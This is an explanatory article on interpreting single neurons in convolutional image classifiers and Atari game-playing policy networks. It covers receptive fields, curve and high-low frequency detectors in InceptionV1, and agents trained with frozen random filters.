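# Interpreting individual neurons in convolutional networks that turn images into actions

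## Neurons, channels and labels in a network that turns images into actions

A convolutional neural network takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new grids from the previous ones. These networks are best known for sorting photographs into categories, but they can also output actions, such as a button to press in a video game, an angle for a steering wheel or a movement of a robot arm. A network that maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions, is called a policy network, or policy, and the player, car or robot that carries out the actions is called the agent. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs are good. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, researchers have to find out afterwards what each part computes. One way to begin is to find out what activates a single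 neuron and give it a label such as "coin" or "vertical edge".

### From filter to neuron

A colour image enters the network as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights, for instance 7 pixels wide, 7 high and 3 colours deep, which makes 147 weights. To apply it at one position, the network multiplies each of the 147 numbers in a 7×7 patch of the image by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative result with zero. The result is a single number, the activation. The filter then moves one pixel along, and the same 147 weights produce the next activation. Sweeping the filter across the whole image produces a map of activations, which are high wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The distance the filter moves each time is its stride. A stride of 2 skips every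 other position and gives a map half as wide and half as high.

A layer contains many filters, and each produces its own map, or channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* represents the activations as a cube, with position in the image along two axes and the channel along the third. Each filter in the next layer covers all the channels, so a 5×5 filter applied to 16 channels has 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 weights. It combines the earlier patterns into new ones.

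A filter and its map count as one neuron here because all the cells in a channel share the same weights. They compute the same function, each on its own patch of the image, so a description that fits one cell fits the rest. Some authors instead call every cell of the cube a neuron. The Atari-playing network in Norton (2026), *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has 64 filters in its last convolutional layer, each with a 7×7 map, so that layer has 64 neurons by the first definition and 3,136, one per activation, by the second. Fully connected layers usually follow the convolutional layers. Each of their neurons has a separate weight for every activation in the layer below and outputs one number instead of a map.

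### How much of the image one activation depends on

The receptive field of an activation is the patch of the input image that can affect it. In the first layer, this patch is the size of the filter. A filter in the second layer covers several neighbouring activations, each with its own patch of pixels, so its field is wider, and the field keeps growing with depth. It grows faster after layers with a stride above 1, because neighbouring activations after such a layer lie further apart in the original image. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a closed formula for networks with a single path from input to output. The width of the field is 1 plus a sum over the layers, where each layer contributes its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers.

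Take a 7×7 convolution, then 2×2 pooling with stride 2 (an operation that condenses each block of four activations into one), then two 5×5 convolutions:

| Layer | Width | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7×7 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8×8 |
| Convolution | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16×16 |
| Convolution | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 24×24 |

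The sum is 6 + 1 + 8 + 8 + 1 = 24. An agent trained on the platform game CoinRun begins with these layers and receives frames of 64×64 pixels, so an activation at this depth depends on at most 24×24 pixels, about a seventh of the frame. That area is large enough to detect a coin or an enemy, but only later layers can compute that the two are on opposite sides of the screen.

The calculated receptive field is an upper limit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that the influence of pixels follows a Gaussian curve, and that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the calculated field. So when a researcher cuts out the full patch behind a strong activation, an object near the patch's edge may have had almost no effect on that activation.

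### Policy and value

Many policies have two outputs. The policy output gives one number z for each available action, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The probability of action a is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of exp(z_b) over all actions b. The agent then draws its next action at random according to these probabilities. The value output is a single number that estimates the future reward from the present state. This is the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. *Reconfiguration of pivoting cube ensembles under local sensing constraints* (2025) trains a convolutional policy to move groups of cubes. One part of the network produces the action probabilities, and another, needed only during training, estimates the value of the current state.

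In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and collects rewards, and training changes the weights so that actions with better results than expected become more probable. In imitation learning, the network receives recorded observations, and training changes the weights until it reproduces the actions that a person or another expert took. The value output is used mostly in reinforcement learning, where it estimates the expected result. The action and value outputs often share earlier layers, so a neuron in those layers can affect either output.

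### What changes when the output is an action

Most methods for labelling neurons come from work on photograph classifiers, whose inputs are more varied than a policy's. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, must handle animals, vehicles and furniture in any light and from any angle, whereas a game may contain a few dozen small drawings that look identical each time. A handful of pixels can be enough to tell a coin from everything else in the game, and training then need not produce anything that a person would recognise as a coin detector in other pictures. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, and the agent's own behaviour determines which frames appear.

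Position also matters more. A dog can be anywhere in a photograph, but many games keep the player's figure at the centre of the screen and the score or a speed gauge in a corner. The same filter can therefore respond to the gauge in the corner and to an unrelated object elsewhere, and the network can tell the two apart by position. A label based on one part of the screen would miss one of these responses.

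Labels for visible objects don't cover everything a policy network computes. A classifier's outputs name things, so its earlier layers can be expected to detect parts of those things, such as wheels for "car" or ears for "dog". A policy network instead outputs an action, such as "left" or "jump", or a number for expected reward. An object in the image matters only if it changes one of these outputs, and the network also has to compute things that are not in the image, such as future moves. In an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies channels that are active on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move.

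### The basic tools

Dataset examples are the real inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Researchers find them by running many frames through the network and ranking the frames by the neuron's activation. Feature visualisation produces an artificial image by starting from noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Attribution divides an output, such as the value estimate, among the inputs or activations according to how much each contributed.

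Other tools change the network while it runs. Ablation sets a neuron to zero or to its average value, and the researcher measures what the network can no longer do as well. Resampling replaces the neuron's activations with those from another input, such as a frame with the coin in a different place. The later layers then receive values that occur in practice, which is not always true of zero.

Two other tools work on a whole layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as "an enemy is near", from the layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that represents those activations with a few features from a much larger set. Researchers hope these features are easier to name than the neurons.

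### Responding, responding selectively, and being used

"This neuron detects coins" can mean that a coin activates the neuron, that only a coin activates it, or that the network relies on it for information about coins when picking actions or estimating value. People who disagree about whether a neuron detects something often mean different things by "detects".

A neuron responds to coins if the probability of a high activation given a coin is high. It responds selectively to coins if the probability of a coin given a high activation is high. A neuron that is active for every coin and every yellow box meets only the first condition, while one that is active for a tenth of all coins and nothing else meets only the second. Both probabilities can be high even if the neuron responds to something that merely appears alongside the coin. *Curve Detectors*, a study of an image classifier, used attribution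 and artificial drawings of curves to show that one neuron responds to curved outlines, although many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks and would, on their own, suggest a clock detector. If the coin in a game always lies next to a wall, researchers can't tell from recorded frames whether a neuron responds to the coin or to the end of the wall, so they have to edit the frame and move the coin.

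Whether the network uses a neuron depends on the neuron's effects downstream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires all three properties in an example from language models. A neuron stands for "blue" if it is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher manipulates it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) draws on philosophy and neuroscience to distinguish the information a state carries from the information the system uses. An internal state may carry information that is useless for the task, such as the detailed texture of a maze's walls in the brain of a rat looking for food. Even information that is relevant to the agent's goals and easy to read out may have no effect on behaviour. A successful probe therefore shows little about use. Barez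 and colleagues accept probes as evidence that a property is present in the activations, but not that the model relies on it.

Ablation, or removing a neuron, gives more direct evidence of what the network uses that neuron for than its responses do. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a neuron selective for beds from an image classifier badly damages recognition of bed-related classes, as expected if the network uses the neuron for what it responds to. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which reviews such experiments, points out that removing a neuron sometimes damages recognition of a different class from the one it was selective for.

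Norton's Pong-playing agent shows how hard the "because of X" part can be to establish in a policy. Its convolutional filters kept their random starting weights, and training changed only the later layers. The agent reached expert play with just three active neurons out of 64 in its first fully connected layer. Norton measured how well each neuron's activation separates the actions up, down and stay. Two neurons scored 0.72 and 0.80, and the third scored 0.014. Yet ablating the third neuron cut the agent's game score from +19.4 to +7.4, where the worst possible score is −21. Norton's explanation is that this neuron encodes value, with which it has a correlation of 0.52. That seems incomplete, because one of the other two neurons correlates with value about as strongly (0.51), and the value output does not choose moves during play, so the ablation must have lowered the score through the policy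 output. The neuron may matter only in combination with the other two, or setting it to zero may have given the later layers inputs unlike those they had in training. It is still unclear what the network uses the neuron for.

### Neurons that match no concept

Many neurons fit none of the available labels well. Some respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic and suspect that they arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Other neurons respond to one definite thing that nobody had thought to include among the labels. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by neurons that turned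 out to respond to fine detail on one side of the patch and smooth texture on the other, a useful sign of an object's edge against a blurred background. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that have no natural description in human terms. Inactive neurons, such as the 61 in Norton's Pong agent, need no label.

A neuron is unlabelled when a particular method finds no label that fits it, and a different method or a longer list of labels may find one. Evidence from classifiers suggests that unlabelled neurons can still matter. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes ablation experiments in which neurons with no clear preference for any class were as likely to be important for overall accuracy as neurons with an obvious one. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units* favours measuring the effect on the worst-hit class instead. By that measure, selectivity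 and importance are weakly linked, with a correlation of about 0.2 in magnitude. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a single class, but many others made no difference to any class.

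## The early layers of an image classifier, neuron by neuron

Much of what researchers expect to find in early convolutional layers comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014 and trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers into families, or groups of neurons that respond to similar things. They relied on feature visualisations, dataset examples and the weights between each neuron and the layers before and after it. They wrote whole articles about a few neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others. They suspect that some families reflect real divisions in the network but describe many others as categories of convenience.

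### The families, from edges to heads

| Layer | Neurons | Families that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabors, low-frequency patterns, colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, colour centre-surround |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, high-low frequency boundaries, small circles and eyes, triangles, black and white |
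| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, larger curves, circles, spirals, fur, early heads |

A Gabor filter is a block of weights with alternating positive and negative stripes that fade towards the sides. It activates strongly when an edge between light and dark crosses its patch of the image at the angle of the stripes. A colour contrast neuron responds to one hue on one side of the patch and roughly the opposite hue on the other, such as blue against yellow. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of other networks. Olah and colleagues think the training signal reached the first layer only weakly, because the network predates batch normalisation and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train. A later version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation has cleaner filters, which fits this explanation.

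Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs, in which one filter is the negative of the other. The second layer uses these pairs to build "complex Gabor" neurons, which respond to an edge whichever side is dark. If one filter's weighted sum at some position is x, the other's is −x. After the network replaces negative values with zero, one of the two is |x| and the other is zero, so a neuron that adds them receives |x|. Complex Gabors also have positive weights from several filters with similar angles and slightly different offsets, so their response depends less on the exact position of the edge.

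In the third layer, neurons begin to respond to simple shapes. Line detectors respond more to a single long line than to a striped pattern. Other neurons respond to corners, to tiny curves or to lines that spread apart, and one neuron responds to a very small circle. Colour centre-surround neurons respond to one hue in the middle of the patch and the opposite hue around it. Most shape neurons also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape, so a line detector responds somewhat to a gentle curve that runs along its line.

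The fourth layer adds black and white detectors. Nearly all of their large weights are negative and come from colour neurons, so any colour in the patch lowers their activation. Triangle detectors also appear in this layer. They respond to triangles, but the next layer mostly seems to use them to detect several edges at once, or combines them with many other neurons to detect convex boundaries.

Some neurons in the fifth layer still respond to little more than colour contrast, while others detect object boundaries or, crudely, small heads. Boundary detectors combine edges with changes in colour and texture, and mostly ignore the direction of the change. One family of neurons responds to places where fur parts, like a parting in hair. *An Overview of Early Vision* attributes this family to the many dogs in ImageNet, so it probably reflects the dataset more than vision in general.

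The families vary widely in size. Gabor filters and colour contrast together make up 85% of the first layer's filters, according to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs* in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, which leaves about ten of the 64 outside both families. Line detectors make up about a quarter of the third layer, or 48 neurons. The best-studied families are much smaller. The fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up 6% of the fourth layer, and the ten curve detectors make up 2% of the fifth.

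The share of neurons that remain unclear is harder to estimate, because a neuron can be assigned to a family without anyone having studied it closely. Olah's team estimated in 2020 that it had covered about 80% of early vision. It understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in the whole network well. The fifth layer was particularly difficult because many of its neurons can't be described simply in terms of edges and textures, but aren't yet specific to any object. Some seem to be early stages of detectors for an animal's body part, but they still respond to many other things.

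A family often consists of many versions of one pattern. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes curve, line and edge detectors that differ only in angle, and centre-surround neurons that differ only in hue. Circle detectors differ in size, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored copies more common, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left and right. This repetition saves researchers a lot of work, because an explanation of one curve detector largely covers the other nine.

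### How weights build a curve detector

The ten curve detectors in the fifth layer respond to curved lines and outlines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Their main inputs are smaller curve detectors and line detectors in the fourth layer. Those detectors are built from third-layer neurons that combine short Gabor edges end to end, so researchers can follow the whole computation back to the pixels.

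The network connects each earlier neuron to each curve detector with a 5×5 grid of weights. At position (x, y), before negative values become zero, the curve detector computes

b + Σ_c Σ_{i,j} W_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j)

where b is a constant, c runs over the earlier neurons, a_c is the activation of neuron c, and i and j run from −2 to 2 across the grid.

Olah and colleagues found in *Zoom In* that when an earlier neuron responds to small curves at the same angle as the curve detector, the positive weights in the grid connecting the two form an arc, with weights near or below zero around them. When an arc appears in the image, the earlier neuron is active at each point along it. These activations line up with the positive weights, so their weighted sum is large. A straight line lines up with the arc of weights only near the point where they touch, so its sum is smaller.

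The earlier neurons for the opposite angle have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the sum. *Curve Detectors* describes fourth-layer curve neurons that also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and these negative weights probably explain why the fifth-layer neurons don't. If an earlier neuron's angle is close but not identical to the curve detector's, its positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc that it matches better. The whole arrangement of weights rotates with the curve detector's angle.

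A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from neurons that respond to a colour change across the line, for every pair of hues, and negative weights from neurons that respond to a colour change along it. It can therefore use colour as evidence of a boundary without depending on a particular colour.

This account simplifies the network slightly. InceptionV1 condenses the earlier channels into a smaller number, sets negative values to zero, and then applies the 5×5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights of the first and last steps together and ignored the middle one. They also don't understand the role of many small weights.

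### Testing the label

The label "curve detector", like any label of this kind, implies that these neurons respond to curves and do so selectively. *Curve Detectors* also claims that they respond to many kinds of curve and together cover all angles. Checking all four claims requires more than one test.

Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 dataset images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 3b:379. The images covered the neuron's full activation range, including the negative values that the network later discards. The strongest activations came from clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

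So a strong activation is good evidence of a curve, but it is less certain that a curve will activate the neuron strongly. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images that Cammarata's labels would count as curves seem to fall among the weak or absent activations. Labelling errors may explain part of this, since strong activations are so rare that a few mistakes among the many weak ones can outnumber them. When the researchers weighted each case by the size of its activation, to approximate its effect on later layers, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers ascribe the large remainder to labelling errors and noisy images.

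They supported this explanation with attribution drawings, which showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as having none. These drawings are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show the patterns that activate the earlier neurons responsible for the response, and many of those neurons are curve detectors themselves. A drawing built from them is likely to contain curves even if a person would find none in the photograph.

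Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem, because the researcher chooses the radius and angle. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour and fill made little difference, and the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. To test whether any shape at the right angle would activate them, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them. The activation rose as the corners became more like curves. One weakness was that barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

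In another test, the researchers gradually rotated photographs that activated one curve detector. Its activation fell off in a bell-shaped curve while the next neuron's rose. The ten neurons' preferred angles are spaced unevenly around the circle, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers thought that "double curve" neurons, which have two preferred angles each, helped to fill these gaps.

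The remaining tests rely on the weights. The grids described above amount to a method for detecting curves, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign in them that anything else activates the neurons. In the next layer, the neurons that receive strong weights from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if the network uses the curve detectors to detect curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built a small network with weights they set by hand according to their explanation. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and angles much as those in the trained network did.

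I find the hand-built network the most demanding of these tests, since a vague or mistaken explanation would not have produced working weights.

The comparison used drawn curves, however, so it could not reveal a rare second function that only shows up in photographs. The researchers had guessed the main function at first glance and expected to need a week to study the family, but reaching this level of certainty took months.

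### High-low frequency detectors

The same methods also worked for neurons that detect something less obvious than curves. The fourth layer has fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail beside smooth texture and had at first puzzled Olah and colleagues. They are often active at the edge of a sharp object, such as a hummingbird's feathered head. But as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out, they also respond where there is no object boundary, for instance to the text of a watermark, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong label.

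All fifteen detectors draw on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine textures at any angle and one that responds to coarse textures. Each detector has positive weights from the fine group on one side of its grid and negative weights on the other. Its weights from the coarse group are reversed. The position of the dividing line sets the detector's angle.

In the fifth layer, these detectors serve mainly as evidence of a boundary between objects. Of the twenty neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries, mostly regardless of which side has the fine detail. Negative weights are also useful here, because the absence of a change in texture suggests that a region belongs to a single object.

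### Whether the same families recur

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed curve detectors in four networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) and reported similar early neurons in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives more specific evidence for high-low frequency detectors. It reports them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 as well, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 also show that these detectors are built the same way, from a fine and a coarse component.

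Entezari and Bair (2019), a separate group, had found something similar while studying why some neurons in the macaque visual cortex respond selectively to blur. They tested AlexNet with simple shapes and found a prominent set of neurons that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. Since they were not looking for InceptionV1's families, their result is better evidence than another search by the team that described those families would be.

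In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find more curve features, each spread over several neurons, at angles that the single-neuron detectors miss. The ten neurons are real curve detectors, but they do not cover all the curves that the layer represents. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count.

Babaiee and colleagues made a broader claim about recurrence, the "master key filters" hypothesis, which holds that trained filters converge on a small universal set whatever the dataset, network design or layer depth. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) recounts how they compressed each 7×7 filter into a single number, generated candidate filters along that scale, and searched for the smallest set that could replace the filters of a network called ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. The set has eight filters.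 But the hypothesis covers depthwise-separable networks, in which each spatial filter is applied to only one channel and a separate step mixes the channels. The same filter can contribute to a fur detector or a colour detector, depending on the channel, so recurring filters in such networks do not show that the labelled families recur.

*Zoom In* mentioned that some neuroscientists thought high-low frequency detectors might be a feature that researchers find first in artificial networks and later in brains. In 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, by Ding, Tran and colleagues, described mouse neurons with two-part receptive fields. One part responds to a fine texture even if the texture shifts, and the other responds to a coarse pattern in a fixed position. The researchers used neural networks to predict which images would activate each neuron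 most, and experiments in live mice confirmed the predictions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains*. The division into fine and coarse sides closely resembles InceptionV1's detectors, except that the coarse side of the mouse neurons requires a particular pattern, while InceptionV1's detectors respond to coarse texture in general.

The artificial networks in these comparisons learned from photographs, which contain blurred backgrounds, shading and fur. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* says that a network trained on a synthetic dataset might not develop high-low frequency detectors. Many game screens have flat colours and no blur, so filters learned from Atari games, for example, may not fall into the same families.

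## Atari agents: learned filters, object detectors and random filters

Games for the Atari 2600 console are a standard test for reinforcement learning. Most of the agents researchers have examined use the same small network design, which comes from DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that DeepMind published in 2015. The game produces colour frames of 210×160 pixels. Before a frame reaches the network, a program converts it to grey, shrinks it to 84×84 pixels and stacks it with the previous three frames. The stack is needed because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

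| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Filter width | Stride | Map | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | 8 | 4 | 20×20 | 8×8 |
| Second | 64 | 4 | 2 | 9×9 | 20×20 |
| Third | 64 | 3 | 1 | 7×7 | 36×36 |

These 160 neurons are less than a sixth of the number in InceptionV1's first five layers. The third layer's 3,136 activations feed a fully connected layer, which has 512 neurons in DQN. The output layer has one neuron per action. In DQN and other value-based agents, each output is a Q-value, the future reward the network predicts if the agent takes that action. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

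The network takes the four frames as separate input channels, as an image classifier takes red, green and blue. A first-layer filter therefore has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights, with one 8×8 grid for each frame. If the grids for newer and older frames have opposite signs, their contributions can cancel wherever the picture stays the same, so the neuron responds mainly to change.

### What the first layer learns

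*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collected agents for 55 games from seven training algorithms. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X are value-based, while A2C and IMPALA adjust the action probabilities directly. All five use gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the training objective. The other two, ES and Deep GA, are evolutionary algorithms, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that raise the score.

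Edge detectors resembling Gabor filters sometimes appear in the gradient-trained agents, but they are never as crisp as those in photograph classifiers. Such and colleagues suggest this is because Atari games are visually simpler than natural images. The edge-like structure seems to come from learning, because the filters look more random in Venture, a game that DQN and A2C often fail to learn. The evolved agents' filters look irregular even in games where these agents score about as well as the others, so an agent can score well without regular filters.

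In the gradient-trained agents, the weights for older frames are usually weaker than those for the newest one, perhaps because the newest frame has more influence on the reward. The evolved agents don't show this preference. Weight size is only a rough guide to what a network uses, but here it agrees fairly well with other evidence. Such and colleagues ranked the games by how strongly DQN's filters weight the past. Another team had used information theory to identify eight games in which DQN uses memory, and these included three of the top four in the ranking.

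### A submarine detector in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and must surface before the oxygen runs out. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) recorded all 512 activations of DQN's last hidden layer in 120,000 game states and mapped the states so that those with similar activations were close together. The Seaquest states grouped by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver on board. The layer as a whole therefore distinguishes these situations, but the map can't show whether any single neuron does.

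Such and colleagues found a more specific detector by making videos that show every activation in the network beside the game. In an Ape-X agent, the brightest neuron in the third convolutional layer followed the submarine. A convolutional neuron's map keeps the layout of the screen, so the bright spot on the 7×7 map moved with the submarine.

They checked this impression with an automatic search for the neuron's dataset examples. The program used the receptive field to cut out the patch of the screen that produced each top activation. The top patches showed submarines.

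The patches show what the strongest activations have in common, and the film shows the neuron's activation following the submarine through ordinary play. Neither tool changes the frame or the network, so they can't show whether the agent relies on this neuron to steer. Such and colleagues found no comparable neuron in the evolved agents, whose activations seemed more spread out.

The patch search also found two informative neurons in the first layer of a Rainbow agent. One always reached its highest activation at the same place on the screen. Such and colleagues think that filters of this kind detect the screen's edges and give later layers a fixed point for locating other things. The other neuron responds to things that blink. In Seaquest these include a nearly empty oxygen meter and, at times, a submarine that is about to run out of air, so they also call it an oxygen detector. "Blinking"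 is the safer label, because an 8×8 patch over four frames is enough to detect a blink but not its cause. The link between blinking and oxygen comes from the game, and later layers may well use it.

### Artificial inputs

Feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, gave mixed results. Such and colleagues optimised stacks of four frames to activate chosen neurons, shifting the image slightly between steps and sometimes penalising roughness or unnecessary pixels. The images for first-layer neurons in DQN and Rainbow showed edge-like patterns. In Pong, the images for third-layer neurons showed vertical lines and small ball-like shapes. The image for one fully connected neuron in a Rainbow agent for Freeway, a game about crossing a road, resembled traffic lanes.

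Some of these images made sense only when compared with real frames. The image for one third-layer neuron in Seaquest contained blinking objects, and the patch search showed that the neuron responded most strongly when the submarine was blinking and about to explode. Another neuron's image was unclear, but its top patches showed the submarine near the surface. Among the output neurons, the image for one of Rainbow's, which represents the probability of a low reward, showed a recognisable submarine and seabed, but the researchers could not interpret the images for DQN's Q-values.

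Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had less success with the ordinary method, which produced images far from any valid game state even with the usual penalties. The two findings are compatible, since an edge or a ball-like blob can be informative about an early neuron without looking like a game. The method also failed on an agent for CoinRun.

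Rupprecht and colleagues instead trained a second network to generate plausible game frames, then searched for frames that produced a chosen output. In Seaquest, frames that raised the Q-values of various actions often showed low oxygen, although the only sensible response to low oxygen is to surface. The researchers then watched the agent play and found that it died mainly from suffocation. This method is good at finding flaws in behaviour but riskier for labelling neurons, because the generator may leave out small details that matter to the agent. When an agent played Q\*bert from regenerated frames, its average score fell from 64 to 31, though its Pong score stayed at 14.

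### Agents with random filters

If irregular filters can support good play, an agent may not need trained filters. Norton tested this in the July 2026 study with the three-neuron Pong agent. The agents had the standard three convolutional layers, with random, frozen weights. After these came trained fully connected layers, usually two of 64 neurons each, and then the policy and value outputs. Norton trained every layer of the control agents.

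Five agents with frozen filters finished Pong with scores between +16.3 and +20.1, close to the controls' +20.7. But they needed 45 to 125 million steps to reach an average score of zero, while the controls needed fewer than 5 million. In Breakout, three agents with frozen filters scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for a trained network.

Those Breakout scores come from a version without "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. When the game repeated actions a quarter of the time, the same three agents scored 130, 26 and 26, and the trained network still scored 298. Only the trained network had been trained under these conditions, so the difference in scores partly reflects that training.

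Norton then counted the active neurons (those with an average activation above 0.01) in the first fully connected layer. These counts exclude the convolutional neurons.

| Game | Active of 64, frozen filters | Active of 64, trained filters |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, no sticky actions | 3–8 | 58–64 |
| Pong, sticky actions phased in | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout, sticky actions | 17–25 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders, sticky actions | 42 | 61 |
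| Freeway | 2–5 | 49–64 |

Norton's summary gives a range of one to three active neurons for the first row, but the five expert agents had between three and eight. The agents with only one or two came from a different training program, and all of them lost more points than they won.

In Pong, setting the inactive neurons to zero barely changed the score, so those neurons are irrelevant. Setting all the active ones to zero reduced every agent's score to −21, the worst possible, including the controls with 64 active neurons. Any network whose play depends on the screen would fail this test, because the later layers would receive almost the same input for every frame. The result therefore doesn't confirm Norton's claim that the active neurons carry all the information the agent needs.

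The test is more useful in Freeway, where always pressing "up" earns about 65% of the best score. Removing the active neurons made no difference to several Freeway agents. One agent, whose policy did not depend on the screen, scored 21.1 without any active neurons in either fully connected layer.

In the three-neuron Pong agent, no single neuron, including the one Norton describes as encoding value, predicts more than 27% of the variation in the value output. A small network given all three predicts 99.3%, which is expected because the later layers compute the value almost entirely from these activations. Even in an agent this small, labeling each neuron separately misses part of what they represent together.

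The samples are small. The Space Invaders figure comes from two agents, and the Pong agents with 5 to 11 active neurons are three that passed an early screening of about 20. With the other training program, about a quarter of the random filter sets led to learning in Pong. When Norton changed how the policy output's starting weights were chosen, about a quarter succeeded again, but they were all different sets. So whether a set of random filters works for Pong also depends on the starting weights of the later layers.

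### What random filters mean for labels

A filter with random weights can still be useful because its activation changes when a ball enters its patch, and the location of the change in the map gives the ball's position. Later layers can combine many such changes even if no single filter is a ball detector. Norton trained a linear probe to predict an expert's actions in Pong from the frozen filters' 3,136 activations. The probe was right 90.9% of the time, using information spread over 1,091 of the activations, about a third.

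This makes it harder to label early neurons in any game agent. Even a random filter responds most strongly to some patch in every frame, and in a game with so few different objects, its top patches will often look alike. Someone who looked only at those patches could easily give the filter a label. A random filter that happened to match a bright border would even look like the fixed-location neuron in Seaquest. Rupprecht and colleagues mention a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output and can look believable even for networks with random weights.

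One control is to run the same search on the network before training. This is easy for the agents the Atari Model Zoo team trained, because the zoo includes a copy of each network with its starting weights. If the untrained network has equally convincing submarine detectors, the label may still describe what activates the neuron, but it isn't evidence that training produced a submarine detector.

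Training the filters can still help. The agents with frozen random filters were slower in Pong and weaker in Breakout, and an earlier study by Stooke and colleagues found that frozen random filters did much worse than trained ones in four Atari games.

### Why so few neurons stayed active

Norton's July study concluded that the number of active neurons reflects a game's complexity, with few for Pong and many for Space Invaders. In November, Norton withdrew that conclusion in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026). The counts depend heavily on the brightness of the unchanging background.

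Each screen gives the first fully connected layer a list of 3,136 activations. Let μ be the average of these lists over many screens. Norton defines the offset as

γ = ‖μ‖ / √(sum of the variances of the 3,136 activations)

The offset is the distance of the average list from zero, divided by a measure of how much the lists differ between screens. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, and random filters pass this on, so the median offset for Pong is 27.5.

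A fully connected neuron with weights w and constant b computes w · x + b for an input list x. Writing x as μ plus a deviation d gives w · μ + w · d + b. When the offset μ is large, w · μ usually outweighs w · d, so the sum has the same sign on every screen. If that sign is negative, the neuron always outputs zero and receives no training signal, so ordinary training can't revive it. Neurons can also die during training, because one update changes all 3,136 weights and can push the sum below zero, though Norton has weaker evidence for this part.

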